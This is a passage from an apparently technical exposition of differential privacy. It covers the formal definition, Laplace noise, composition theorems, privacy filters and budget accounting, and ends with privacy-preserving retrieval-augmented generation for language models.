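The random noise that protected people best in the Census Bureau's tests followed a 2006 definition of what the noise should achieve. No useful database can guarantee that nobody will learn anything new about a person from it. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, describe a health insurer that reads a study linking smoking to lung disease and raises the premiums of all smokers. Alice, who smokes, pays more even if she took no part in the study.

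Alice's premium would rise whether or not the study used her data, so using it did not cause the harm. Dwork and colleagues therefore set a more modest goal in their 2006 paper, which was that changing one person's data should barely change the probability of any output. Researchers now call this guarantee **differential privacy**.

### The definition

Let *M* be a program that takes a dataset and produces an output partly at random. It satisfies **(ε, δ)-differential privacy** if, for any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

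Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) is in *S*] + δ.

The set *S* could be all counts above 40, or all transcripts that would lead an employer to reject an applicant. The limit applies in both directions because *x* and *x*′ are interchangeable.

The number ε (epsilon) controls how far the probabilities can differ, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor *e*^ε is about 1.1, so if an output has a 10 percent chance with one dataset, it has a chance of between 9 and 11 percent with the other (taking δ as zero). At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000.

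The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. The 2006 definition did not include it, and Kasiviswanathan and Smith credit it to Dwork, Kenthapadi, McSherry, Mironov and Naor. δ has to be tiny. Suppose a program picks one of *n* people at random and publishes that person's name and diagnosis. Changing Ann's diagnosis affects the output only if the program picks Ann, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The program therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*n*, although it exposes somebody every time.

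With δ = 0, no value of ε would permit this program, because the output "Ann is ill" has probability 1/*n* if she is ill and zero if she is not, and no multiple of zero reaches 1/*n*. This is why the definition limits the ratio between probabilities and not just the difference. Kasiviswanathan and Smith found that the guarantee is meaningful when δ is below about ε²/*n*. For a million people and ε = 0.1, that bound is one in 100 million.

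### Adding noise to a count

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a disease. Changing one patient's data changes the count by at most 1, so the noise only has to hide a difference of 1. Dwork and colleagues add a random number from the **Laplace distribution**, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. With a scale of 1/ε, its density is

*h*(*y*) = (ε/2) *e*^(−ε|*y*|).

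To prove that this is enough, let *c* and *c*′ be the true counts for two datasets that differ in one patient. The hospital publishes the number *t* if the noise is *t* − *c* in one case or *t* − *c*′ in the other. The ratio of the two densities is

*h*(*t* − *c*) / *h*(*t* − *c*′) = *e*^(ε(|*t* − *c*′| − |*t* − *c*|)) ≤ *e*^(ε|*c* − *c*′|) ≤ *e*^ε.

The middle step holds because the distances from *t* to *c* and from *t* to *c*′ differ by at most the distance between *c* and *c*′. Since the limit applies to every *t*, it also applies to every set of outputs, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

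Suppose the hospital uses ε = 1 and publishes 43. If the true count is 40, the noise was 3, which has a density of 0.025. If the true count is 41, the noise was 2, which has a density of 0.068. The second density is 2.7 times the first, the most that ε = 1 allows.

The chance that the noise exceeds *y* in either direction is *e*^(−ε*y*). At ε = 1, the published count is within 3 of the truth 95 percent of the time, and at ε = 0.1 it is within 30. The size of the noise does not depend on the number of patients, so noise that would ruin a count of 12 hardly affects a count of 200,000.

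For other statistics, operators need to know the most that one person's data could change the answer. Dwork and colleagues call this the **sensitivity** and set the scale of the noise to the sensitivity divided by ε. If the college from the earlier examples caps salaries at $25,000, a salary total has a sensitivity of $25,000. At ε = 1, the average size of the noise is also $25,000. An attacker who subtracted one noisy total from another would learn little about Dodd's $15,000 salary, but the noisy totals for 12 people would be of little use to anyone else. For 10,000 employees with the same average salary, the same noise would be about 0.015 percent of the total.

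If each person belongs in exactly one cell of a table of counts, changing a person's data takes 1 from one cell and adds 1 to another. The sensitivity is 2 whether the table has ten cells or ten thousand, so noise of scale 2/ε in every cell is enough. Dwork and colleagues also apply the method to networks. One can ask how many links in a social network would have to change to disconnect it, and changing one link alters the answer by at most 1.

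### What an observer can conclude

Suppose an observer wants to know whether Ann is ill, and already knows every other patient's diagnosis. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing an output *t* are

Pr[ill | *t*] / Pr[well | *t*] = (Pr[ill] / Pr[well]) × (Pr[*t* | ill] / Pr[*t* | well]).

The last fraction is the ratio of the output's probabilities under two datasets that differ only in Ann's data. When δ = 0, this ratio must be between *e*^(−ε) and *e*^ε, so the output can multiply or divide the observer's odds by at most *e*^ε, whatever those odds were before.

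If the observer started with a 1 percent suspicion, the odds were 1 to 99. At ε = 1 they can rise to 2.7 to 99, which is a probability of about 2.7 percent. At ε = 5 they can rise to 148 to 99, or about 60 percent. In general, a starting probability *p* can rise to at most

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*^(−ε)).

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest probability, starting from 1% | Highest probability, starting from 50% |
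|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% | 99.995% |

The guarantee limits the absolute risk of exposure as well as the ratio, as Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) show in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*. This addresses some critics' objection that people care about the absolute risk, not the ratio. At ε = 1, the largest possible rise from any starting probability is about 24.5 percentage points, from about 38 to 62 percent.

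One can also treat the observer as running a statistical test. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) gives the limits on such a test. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people as ill can correctly flag at most 13.6 percent of ill people. At ε = 5, the limit rises to 99.4 percent, which is almost no restriction.

When δ is above zero, these limits can fail, but δ is not the probability that they do. Kazan and colleagues show this with the example of a manager who sees a noisy count of the employees who feel unsupported. The manager initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular employee is one of them. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the manager's estimate would always stay between 48 and 52 percent. With δ at one in ten million, Kazan and colleagues could guarantee this range only with a probability of at least 99 percent.

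### Why outside knowledge matters less

The noise in the Laplace mechanism depends only on how much one person could change the answer. Its operators therefore do not have to guess what an attacker knows or may find out later, whereas query auditing requires information about what a user already knows. At ε = 1, even an observer who knows every other patient's diagnosis can raise a 1 percent suspicion about Ann to at most 2.7 percent.

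The limit on the odds may not hold when the observer does not know the other records. Suppose an observer is sure that either all four flatmates in a household have the flu or none do. The true count is then 4 or 0, so a noisy count at ε = 1 can multiply the odds by *e*⁴, or about 55. Kazan and colleagues note that the simple limit still holds if we assume that people's data are independent, but this assumption is unreasonable for a contagious disease.

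Kasiviswanathan and Smith avoid that assumption by comparing what the observer would conclude with and without one person's data. If the database had replaced one flatmate's entry with a fixed default value, the other three entries would still have revealed most of what the observer learned. When δ = 0, the probability the observer assigns to any conclusion differs between the two cases by a factor of at most *e*^(2ε), whatever the observer believed beforehand. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) applies a similar comparison to the 2020 census and proves slightly weaker limits for an attacker who is unsure about other people's records than for one who knows them.

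### Computing on a protected answer

Once a program has produced a protected output, no amount of further computation can weaken the guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the raw data. This is the **post-processing** property. Let *g* be any calculation on the output, and let *R* be the set of outputs that *g* turns into a result in *S*. Then

Pr[*g*(*M*(*x*)) is in *S*] = Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *R*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) is in *R*] + δ = *e*^ε × Pr[*g*(*M*(*x*′)) is in *S*] + δ.

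If *g* is random, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of its random choices. A hospital can therefore round its noisy counts, replace negative ones with zero or adjust them to agree with each other. These changes may make the figures less accurate, but they do not expose anyone further.

The property also covers attackers, because linear programming, a search of every possible database and analysis by a far more capable AI system are all calculations on the output. Differential privacy therefore doesn't depend on limits to the solver's computing power, unlike cryptographic disguises for a single solver.

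But as Zhang points out, a computation that reads the raw data again is not post-processing. If a gateway gave a solver a protected summary of some problems and later let it open one of the originals, the guarantee for the summary would not cover the original. Nor would it cover an exact statistic about the same people that was published separately.

### One problem or everything a person asks

The definition compares datasets that differ in "one person's data", but some systems protect less than that. The **unit of protection** is whatever may differ between *x* and *x*′, such as one purchase, one document or everything from one person. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the unit as in many ways more important than ε.

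They give the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. Suppose the stand adds noise of scale 1 to the published total to protect single purchases. A rival who knows that everyone else bought 22 can subtract those from the total and conclude that this customer bought about 610. The noise hides whether the customer bought 610 lattes or 611, but not whether they bought a few or several hundred.

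To protect each customer rather than each purchase, the stand could count at most 30 lattes per person and use noise of scale 30/ε. The rival could no longer identify a heavy buyer, but the stand would count only 52 of its 632 sales before adding any noise. A higher cap would lose fewer sales but need more noise. A separate cap for each day would protect what someone did on one day but not a habit repeated every day.

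A gateway faces the same choice. Suppose a poser asks a solver for a new household budget every week for a year, and half of these problems mention clinic visits. Protecting each problem separately could hide whether a given week's problem mentioned a clinic, but not that the poser goes there often. Hiding the habit requires protecting all of the poser's problems together.

Even if the gateway groups problems by poser, it may leave out other people whom the problems describe. In the lecture slides *Differential Privacy*, Mireshghallah gives the example of someone asking Bob whether he has heard about Alice's divorce. The message is about Alice, but she neither wrote nor received it. If three posers mention Alice's divorce, changing what the solver sees about her means changing three people's data.

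### When one person has many records

Dwork and colleagues also worked out what a guarantee for one record means for someone with several, a result now known as **group privacy**. Suppose *x* and *x*′ differ in *m* records. One can change these one at a time, through a chain of datasets *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ that starts at *x* and ends at *x*′. With δ = 0, each step changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most *e*^ε, so

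Pr[*M*(*x*₀) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*₁) is in *S*] ≤ … ≤ *e*^(*m*ε) × Pr[*M*(*x*ₘ) is in *S*].

A guarantee of ε for each record is therefore a guarantee of *m*ε for *m* records together. Zhang applies this to systems in which a language model looks up private documents to answer questions. If such a system protects each document at ε = 10, a patient with twenty documents is guaranteed only ε = 200, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to *e*²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits.

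The allowance δ grows even faster, because each step multiplies the allowances from the steps after it by *e*^ε. For *m* records it becomes

δ(1 + *e*^ε + *e*^(2ε) + … + *e*^((*m* − 1)ε)).

If ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 for each document, the additive term in the privacy bound for a person with two documents is about 2.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee doesn't rule anything out for that person.

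These are upper bounds on the loss, and a closer analysis of a particular system may give a lower one. Without such an analysis, a gateway that has to guarantee ε = 1 for a poser with twenty problems must protect each problem at ε = 0.05. A simple count then needs noise of scale 20 instead of 1.

Group privacy also limits how small a useful ε can be. Replacing all *n* records changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most *e*^(*n*ε). If *n*ε is close to zero, the database gives almost the same answers whatever data it holds, which makes them useless. A database of 1,000 people therefore needs an ε well above 0.001.

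### Judging a claimed guarantee

NIST published the final version of its guidelines in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines are meant to help organisations assess claims such as a software vendor's assurance that nobody could re-identify a person in a database.

In their 2023 draft, Near and Darais treat ε ≤ 1 as strong protection in most cases. Many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and they warn that values at the upper end do not always provide meaningful privacy. They recommend protecting everything one person contributes as the safest default, and avoiding methods that rely on δ where other variants will do. They also advise organisations to use well-tested software instead of writing their own, and to secure the raw data, because the noise does not protect it if it is stolen.

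By these standards, much of the work on language models that look up private documents offers weak guarantees. Zhang reviewed five such systems and found that three were tested mainly near ε = 10, with no justification based on how people would use them. All five analyses protected single documents. Some of the tests used conversations between patients and doctors but did not report how many conversations belonged to each patient, so the results can't be converted into a guarantee for a person. Zhang adds that a claim must state how many answers its ε covers, because the privacy losses from separate answers add up.

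## Adding up privacy loss over many queries

A privacy guarantee for one answer means little to someone whose data is used in hundreds of answers. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for its workers' health care and regularly receives a count of how many are being treated for cancer. If the count goes up on the day a worker takes off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess that the worker has cancer. Adding noise to each count hides the difference between any two, but each new count still reveals a little more. **Composition** is the rule for combining the privacy losses from several releases into one total.

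### Why losses add

Suppose a database answers *k* queries, and answer number *j* satisfies differential privacy with εⱼ and δ = 0. The observer may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. The probability of a whole series of answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ from the dataset *x* is

Pr[*y*₁ | *x*] × Pr[*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁] × … × Pr[*y*ₖ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁].

Now divide this by the same product for a dataset *x*′ that differs in one person's data. The first factor in the top product is at most *e*^(ε₁) times the first factor in the bottom one, the second is at most *e*^(ε₂) times its counterpart, and so on. The ratio of the two products is therefore at most

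*e*^(ε₁) × *e*^(ε₂) × … × *e*^(εₖ) = *e*^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ).

This result is **basic composition**. *Lecture 10* (Smith, 2025) explains why it holds however the observer chooses the queries. Each factor and its counterpart are conditioned on the same earlier answers, so they concern the same query. The proof requires the database to draw new noise for each answer.

If the employer receives 52 weekly counts at ε = 0.1 each, the total ε is 5.2, which allows the odds that a particular worker has cancer to change by a factor of up to about 181. If the answers also have δ allowances, those add up too.

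The answers can come from different databases. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, imagine an attacker who follows Bob's data through many releases. In each round, the attacker picks a privacy program and two databases that differ only in Bob's record, one with his real data and one with junk. The attacker then sees the program's output from one of them. Either every round uses the real data or every round uses the junk, and the attacker has to work out which. The losses still add up across rounds, so a hospital, an employer and a census office can each protect Bob without consulting the others, although his total loss depends on what all of them release.

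### How losses partly cancel

As long as δ is zero, the plain sum is the tightest possible bound on total privacy loss. Suppose a hospital publishes 20 noisy counts, each of which is one higher if Ann is ill, and adds Laplace noise of scale 20 to each. Each count then has ε = 0.05, and the total is 1. If Ann is ill and all 20 noise values are positive, each count gives the strongest possible evidence that she is ill, and the odds of her being ill rise by a factor of *e*, the most that a total ε of 1 allows.

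But the probability of that is only 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Usually some counts point towards the truth and others away from it. An operator willing to ignore very rare outcomes, by allowing a small δ, can therefore promise a much lower total.

To make this precise, researchers define the **privacy loss** of an output *y* as

*L*(*y*) = ln(Pr[*y* | *x*] / Pr[*y* | *x*′]),

where *x* is the real dataset. The loss is random because the output is. A positive loss is evidence for the real dataset, and a negative loss is evidence for the wrong one. When δ = 0, the loss of each answer lies between −ε and ε, and the losses of successive answers add.

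**Randomised response**, an old survey method, shows how much the losses cancel. Ann answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε) and lies otherwise. Each true answer adds ε to the total privacy loss, and each lie subtracts ε. At ε = 0.01, she tells the truth 50.25 percent of the time. If she answers the same question 1,000 times with fresh randomness, she gives about 502.5 true answers and 497.5 lies on average, so the expected total loss is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The standard deviation is about 0.32, so the actual total is usually between −0.6 and 0.7. It would reach the plain sum of 10 only if she told the truth every time.

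### The advanced composition formula

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved that losses cancel in a similar way for every differentially private program. Their proof has two parts.

The first part shows that the average loss of one answer is much smaller than ε. Let *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) be the probabilities of an output under *x* and *x*′. The average loss is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all outputs. One can add the average loss in the other direction, the sum of *q* ln(*q*/*p*), because it is never negative. Together they come to

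the sum of (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*).

The logarithm has absolute value at most ε, and *p* and *q* differ by at most *e*^ε − 1 times the smaller of the two. Since the smaller values add up to at most 1, the average loss is at most ε(*e*^ε − 1). For small ε this bound is about ε², so at ε = 0.01 the average loss is at most about 0.0001.

The second part limits the fluctuations. A theorem called Azuma's inequality applies to sums of bounded random steps, even when each step depends on the earlier ones. Here it implies that the total loss exceeds

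*kε*(*e*^ε − 1) + *tε*√*k*

with a probability of at most *e*^(−*t*²/2). Setting *t* = √(2 ln(1/δ′)) makes that probability δ′. Outputs with a larger loss than this therefore have a combined probability of at most δ′, and all the others satisfy the usual limit on the ratio. The *k* answers together are (ε′, δ′)-differentially private, where

ε′ = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *kε*(*e*^ε − 1).

This is **advanced composition**. If each answer also has its own allowance δ, the total allowance is *kδ* + δ′.

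For 1,000 queries at ε = 0.01, with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 0.01 × 166.2 = 1.66 and the second is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01005 = 0.10, for a total of about 1.76. If we ignore δ′, the odds can change by a factor of about 6, whereas the plain sum of 10 would allow a factor of 22,026.

At ε = 1, the same formula gives 166 + 1,718 = 1,884, which is worse than the plain sum of 1,000. The operator can always use the lower figure, so the plain sum applies here. Smith gives a tighter version that replaces *e*^ε − 1 with (*e*^ε − 1)/(*e*^ε + 1). The table compares the totals for 1,000 queries with δ′ = 10⁻⁶.

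| ε per query | Plain sum | 2010 formula | Tighter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.76 | 1.71 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 407 | 206 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,884 | 628 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 13,110 | 1,856 |

At ε = 1, the tighter formula lowers the bound on total privacy loss from 1,000 to 628, but neither bound gives meaningful protection.

As Zhang points out, the 2010 formula cannot improve on the plain sum, *kε*, once ε reaches ln 2 (about 0.69), because its second term is already at least that large. At smaller ε, it helps only when there are enough queries. With ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, for example, it improves on the plain sum only from the 29th query onwards. A gateway that protects twenty problems from one poser at ε = 0.05 each would gain nothing from it.

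### The best possible total

The formula gives an upper limit, so the true total could be lower. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the lowest total that is valid for every program with a given ε and δ.

They showed that randomised response is the worst case. When δ = 0, anyone who has Ann's randomised answer could use it to imitate the output of any ε-differentially private program on two datasets that differ in her data. By post-processing, that output cannot reveal more than the randomised answer does. When δ is above zero, the worst case also reveals the truth outright with probability δ. One can therefore find the total privacy loss for *k* answers by studying *k* randomised responses.

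If *l* of the *k* responses are true, the total loss is (2*l* − *k*)ε. The probability *P*(*l*) of this follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in *k* tosses of a biased coin. The optimal total is the smallest ε′ for which

the sum of *P*(*l*) × max(0, 1 − *e*^(ε′ − (2*l* − *k*)ε)) over all *l* is at most δ′.

For the twenty problems at ε = 0.05, this gives a total of about 0.87 instead of 1.

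Zhang applies the theorem to systems in which a language model looks up private documents. For 100 responses at ε = 1 each, with a total δ of 10⁻⁶, the optimal total is about 83.5, compared with a plain sum of 100. At ε = 2 it is 199.6 instead of 200, and from ε = 3 upwards it is within 0.001 of the plain sum.

The saving disappears at larger ε because the worst case, in which all 100 randomised responses are true, is no longer rare enough to ignore. At ε = 1, each response is true with probability 0.731, so the chance that all 100 are true is about one in 40 trillion, far below the operator's δ of one in a million. At ε = 2, the probability per response is 0.881, and the chance that all 100 are true is about three in a million, which exceeds δ.

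Even the reduction at ε = 1 has no practical value, because a total of 83.5 still allows the odds to change by a factor of more than 10^36. Good accounting can keep the total of many small losses under control, but it cannot make a system private if each answer reveals a lot. Several of the systems Zhang reviewed have a reported ε of 5 to 10 per response, and for them the optimal theorem lowers the total over 100 responses by less than 0.001.

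Under the 2010 formula, keeping the total at 1 over 1,000 counts with δ′ = 10⁻⁶ requires an ε of about 0.0058 per count. The average error is then about 172 people, compared with 1,000 under basic composition. An error of 172 may be acceptable for a city, but not for a clinic with 300 patients.

When the losses differ from one answer to the next, the exact total is much harder to compute. Over *k* answers, the total loss in the worst case can take up to 2ᵏ different values, compared with only *k* + 1 when the losses are equal. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that computing the exact total is as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult logic puzzle. They also found an efficient way to approximate it as closely as desired. In their tests with equal losses, the optimal total was 30 to 40 percent below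 the one given by the 2010 formula. They built their method into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish.

All these results assume that the operator fixes each ε in advance. Choosing these values during the run raises further questions about how to enforce a budget.

### Accounting that uses the shape of the noise

The optimal theorem is the best one can do knowing only ε and δ, but operators usually know exactly what noise they added. With noise from a normal distribution, the privacy loss is itself normally distributed. If one person can change the answer by at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the loss has at worst a mean of ρ and a variance of 2ρ, where

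ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

Sums of independent normal variables are normal too, so an operator who gives *k* such answers can simply add up their values of ρ.

**Zero-concentrated differential privacy** extends this to other kinds of noise. A program satisfies it with parameter ρ if its loss *L* is at least as well behaved as in the normal case, meaning that

the average of *e*^(*tL*) is at most *e*^(*t*(*t* + 1)ρ) for every *t* ≥ 0.

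These averages give a lot of weight to large losses, and they multiply from one answer to the next, so the values of ρ add even when the queries are adaptive. To convert the total back, one uses the fact that the chance of a loss above ε is at most *e*^(−*tε*) times the average of *e*^(*tL*). Choosing the best *t* gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

**Rényi accounting** records a separate limit for each of several values of *t*, and at the end uses the one that gives the lowest ε. This suits programs whose losses don't behave like those from normally distributed noise. **Numerical accounting** computes the distribution of the total loss directly, to any accuracy the operator wants.

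For comparison, suppose a hospital answers 1,000 counts with normal noise of standard deviation 141, which has the same variance as Laplace noise at ε = 0.01. Each answer has ρ = 0.000025, so the total is 0.025. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the conversion formula gives ε = 1.20. An exact formula for normal noise, which Steinke also proves, gives a tighter bound of 0.94 for the same noise and answers.

Operators can also make the individual losses smaller by using a random sample of the data for each answer. If a program includes each person with probability *p*, and nobody outside knows who was in the sample, an ε guarantee improves to

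ln(1 + *p*(*e*^ε − 1)).

With a 1 percent sample, ε = 1 becomes about 0.017, which is small enough for composition to work well. Zhang notes that this reduction does not apply when a system looks up the documents most relevant to a question, because it selects them by content rather than at random.

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) uses random samples in this way to train a language model on problems that might be confidential. At each step, the method samples problems at random, limits how much any one of them can affect the model, and adds normally distributed noise. An accountant program then combines the privacy losses from all the steps into a total of ε = 8. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model improved 85 to 90 percent as much as it did with the same kind of training without noise.

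That is encouraging for anyone who wants a solver to learn from private problems, but ε = 8 still allows the odds to change by a factor of nearly 3,000. The guarantee also covers only a single problem, not everything one person contributes.

### How much noise is enough

Reconstruction attacks can recover almost all of *n* people's secret bits from about *n* suitably varied counts if the errors are well below √*n*. Composition theorems show how much noise is enough to prevent this.

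Suppose operators want to answer *n* counts about *n* people with a total ε of 1. Under basic composition, each count needs Laplace noise of scale *n*, so the typical error is as large as the number of people and the answers are useless. Advanced composition lets the noise grow with √*n* instead. For a million counts about a million people, with δ = 10⁻⁸, normal noise with a standard deviation of about 6,150 is enough. This is about six times √*n*, or 0.6 percent of the population.

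No method can do much better than this. At ε = 1, an attacker can raise a 50 percent belief about someone's bit to at most 73.1 percent, and so can expect to get at most about 73 percent of random bits right, apart from a tiny allowance for δ. If the errors were small enough for a reconstruction attack to recover nine tenths of the bits, the guarantee would be false. Any method that answers these counts under a total of ε = 1 must therefore have errors of at least a constant times √*n*, the size at which the attacks stop working. The upper and lower limits on the error grow at the same rate, apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of 1/δ.

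Steinke gives a similar limit for any number of counts. Suppose each of *n* people has *k* yes-or-no traits, and a program publishes how many people have each trait. If δ is at most 1/(100*n*) and *k* is at least 200(*e*^ε − 1)²*n*, then for some database the typical error is at least

√*k* / (16(*e*^ε − 1))

people, or *n*/10 if that is smaller. Steinke describes the condition on *k* as a product of the proof method and not a real requirement.

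The proof scores each person by how closely the published figures match that person's traits. Accurate figures match the people in the database better than they match strangers, so the database members' scores must add up to a large total. But under differential privacy, swapping one person for a stranger barely changes the figures, so each person's score must be close to a stranger's on average, which is zero. These two requirements conflict unless the figures are inaccurate. The tracing attacks mentioned earlier use the same scores to test whether someone is in the database.

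Adding separate noise to each answer works poorly when there are far more queries than people, because the noise is as large as the database once the number of queries approaches *n*². Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan described a method that considers all the queries together and builds a single protected summary from which anyone can calculate the answers. For counts, its error is roughly √*n* times the logarithm of the number of queries. This is close to the lowest possible error, because the reconstruction bound for large numbers of random queries also grows with √*n* and only slowly with the number of queries. However, the running time depends on how many different records could exist, which is about a trillion with 40 yes-or-no traits per person.

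## Enforcing a budget, and what happens when it runs out

Composition theorems give the total privacy loss for a series of answers, but they don't stop anyone from asking for one more. To enforce a privacy budget, a program has to stand between the analyst and the data and go through the same steps for every request:

1. Work out the price of the answer, which is its ε (and its δ, if it has one).
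2. Add the price to the cost of all earlier answers.
3. If the total would exceed the budget, refuse.
4. Otherwise, give the noisy answer and record the new total.

Suppose a hospital sets a total budget of ε = 1, and an analyst uses 0.3 on one count and 0.5 on another. A third count at 0.4 would bring the total to 1.2, so the program refuses it. The analyst can still get that count at 0.2, with twice as much noise as at 0.4, but this uses up the budget. The hospital then cannot answer any new question about these patients without breaking its privacy promise. It can keep sharing and reanalysing the old answers, because post-processing uses none of the budget.

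Some query auditors leaked secrets through their refusals. This program does not, because it bases refusals only on how much of the budget a query would use. That depends on the question and the amount of noise, so the analyst could have predicted every refusal. But as with audit logs, one analyst can use up a shared budget on trivial questions, and analysts with separate budgets can pool their answers.

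### Prices chosen during the run

Analysts choose each query, and how much of the privacy budget to use on it, after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) showed in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that the basic composition bound still holds when the privacy parameters are chosen this way, but the advanced composition bound can fail.

The plain sum is safe because no answer can lose more privacy than its own ε. But the advanced formula relies on losses partly cancelling, and an analyst who can stop at any time can wait for a moment when they haven't cancelled. Similarly, if researchers in a drug trial run a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate ten times as the results come in, and stop at the first positive result, they get a false alarm about 19 percent of the time.

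Rogers and colleagues describe an attacker who collects randomised responses and keeps a tally, adding ε when a response points one way and subtracting ε when it points the other. The attacker stops as soon as the tally is unusually high. If the operators then count the answers and apply the advanced formula, the limit they calculate can be wrong more often than δ allows.

Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools for this setting. A **privacy filter** starts with a fixed budget and decides before each answer whether to continue or halt. A **privacy odometer** has no fixed budget and gives a running upper limit on the loss so far. Its guarantee is harder to achieve because all of its readings must be correct at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. They proved that an odometer must sometimes give a higher figure than the advanced formula would. Their odometer's figure is higher by at most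 a factor of about √(ln ln *n*) for *n* records, or 1.6 for a million records, ignoring constants. The gap disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/*n*, as it normally should be.

A filter can avoid this extra cost entirely. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, track the sum of the squares of the prices instead of the number of answers. If *S* is that sum, including the next answer, their filter continues as long as

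√(2*S* ln(1/δ)) + *S*/2 ≤ ε.

The limit on *S* also limits how much the total loss can fluctuate, however the analyst varies the ε of each answer. With a budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, *S* can reach about 0.0349. At ε = 0.01 per answer, the analyst can get 349 answers, compared with 147 under the 2016 filter and 100 under the plain sum. The tighter advanced formula also allows 349, but only if the operators fix everything in advance. Under the limit on *S*, an analyst who has received 200 answers at ε = 0.01 can switch to ε = 0.02 and get 37 more.

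### Retiring one record at a time

These filters charge everyone in the database for every answer, even though many answers barely depend on a given person. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) describes a method that keeps a separate account for each person. Before each answer, the method sets each person's charge according to the most their record could affect that answer. It leaves out anyone whose remaining budget is smaller than their charge, computes the answer from the other records, and charges only the people included.

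With Gaussian noise, each person's privacy loss is the usual ρ, but calculated from their own contribution instead of the largest possible one. Someone who is not in the group being counted has no privacy loss. Suppose a hospital publishes counts for 1,000 illnesses and no patient has more than five of them. Ordinary accounting counts a loss for each patient 1,000 times, while individual accounting does so at most five times. The hospital can therefore give the same guarantee with about 14 times less noise, since √(1,000/5) is about 14.

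The method works because whether the next count includes Ann depends only on her own record and the answers already published. Removing her record doesn't change who else is counted, so the two datasets being compared still differ only by that record.

Each person's remaining budget has to stay secret. A count of cancer patients uses some of Ann's budget only if she has cancer, so anyone who saw her balance fall could infer the diagnosis. Analysts therefore cannot find out who has dropped out. Any patients with more than five illnesses disappear from the later counts, so the published totals become too low, and no one outside knows by how much. Feldman and Zrnic guarantee privacy for any number of queries, but accuracy only for the records that are still active.

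### Paying only for surprises

Sometimes an analyst only wants to know when something unusual happens. Suppose a hospital checks every day whether more than 50 patients have an infection. The **sparse vector technique** lets it keep checking at a fixed cost until the first alarm. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, set out the basic version:

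1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold, once.
2. Each day, add new Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to the count.
3. Report only whether the noisy count is below the noisy threshold.
4. Stop the first time it is not.

The whole run uses ε of the privacy budget, whether it lasts a day or ten years. To see why, suppose changing Ann's data changes each day's count by at most 1. Raising the noisy threshold by 1 then preserves every "below" result, however many there are, and changes the probability by a factor of at most *e*^(ε/2). To preserve the final "above" result, the noise on that day's count may have to rise by 2, which changes the probability by at most another factor of *e*^(ε/2). Multiplied together, the two factors are at most *e*^ε.

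If the hospital wants to continue after an alarm, it starts a new run and uses another ε of the privacy budget. The total privacy loss therefore depends on the number of alarms, not the number of checks. However, the alarm is imprecise. Over 365 daily checks at ε = 1, the largest upward error in the counts is typically a little over 20, so the alarm could easily go off when only 30 patients are infected. But publishing all 365 counts under the plain sum would require noise of scale 365, which would make the results useless.

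### Three budgets for a document store

Repeated questions cause the same problem when a language model looks up private documents to answer them, a method called **retrieval-augmented generation**. Researchers have tried deducting from the privacy budget for each answer, for each document, and only once, when making a protected copy of the document store.

Koga and colleagues set a privacy budget for each answer. Their system divides the relevant documents among several copies of a language model, which vote on the next word. It then adds noise to the votes and picks a winner. Each document can change only one vote, but every word still uses some of the budget. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, their first version ran out of budget after "The Great Gatsby is a", before it could produce the word "novel".

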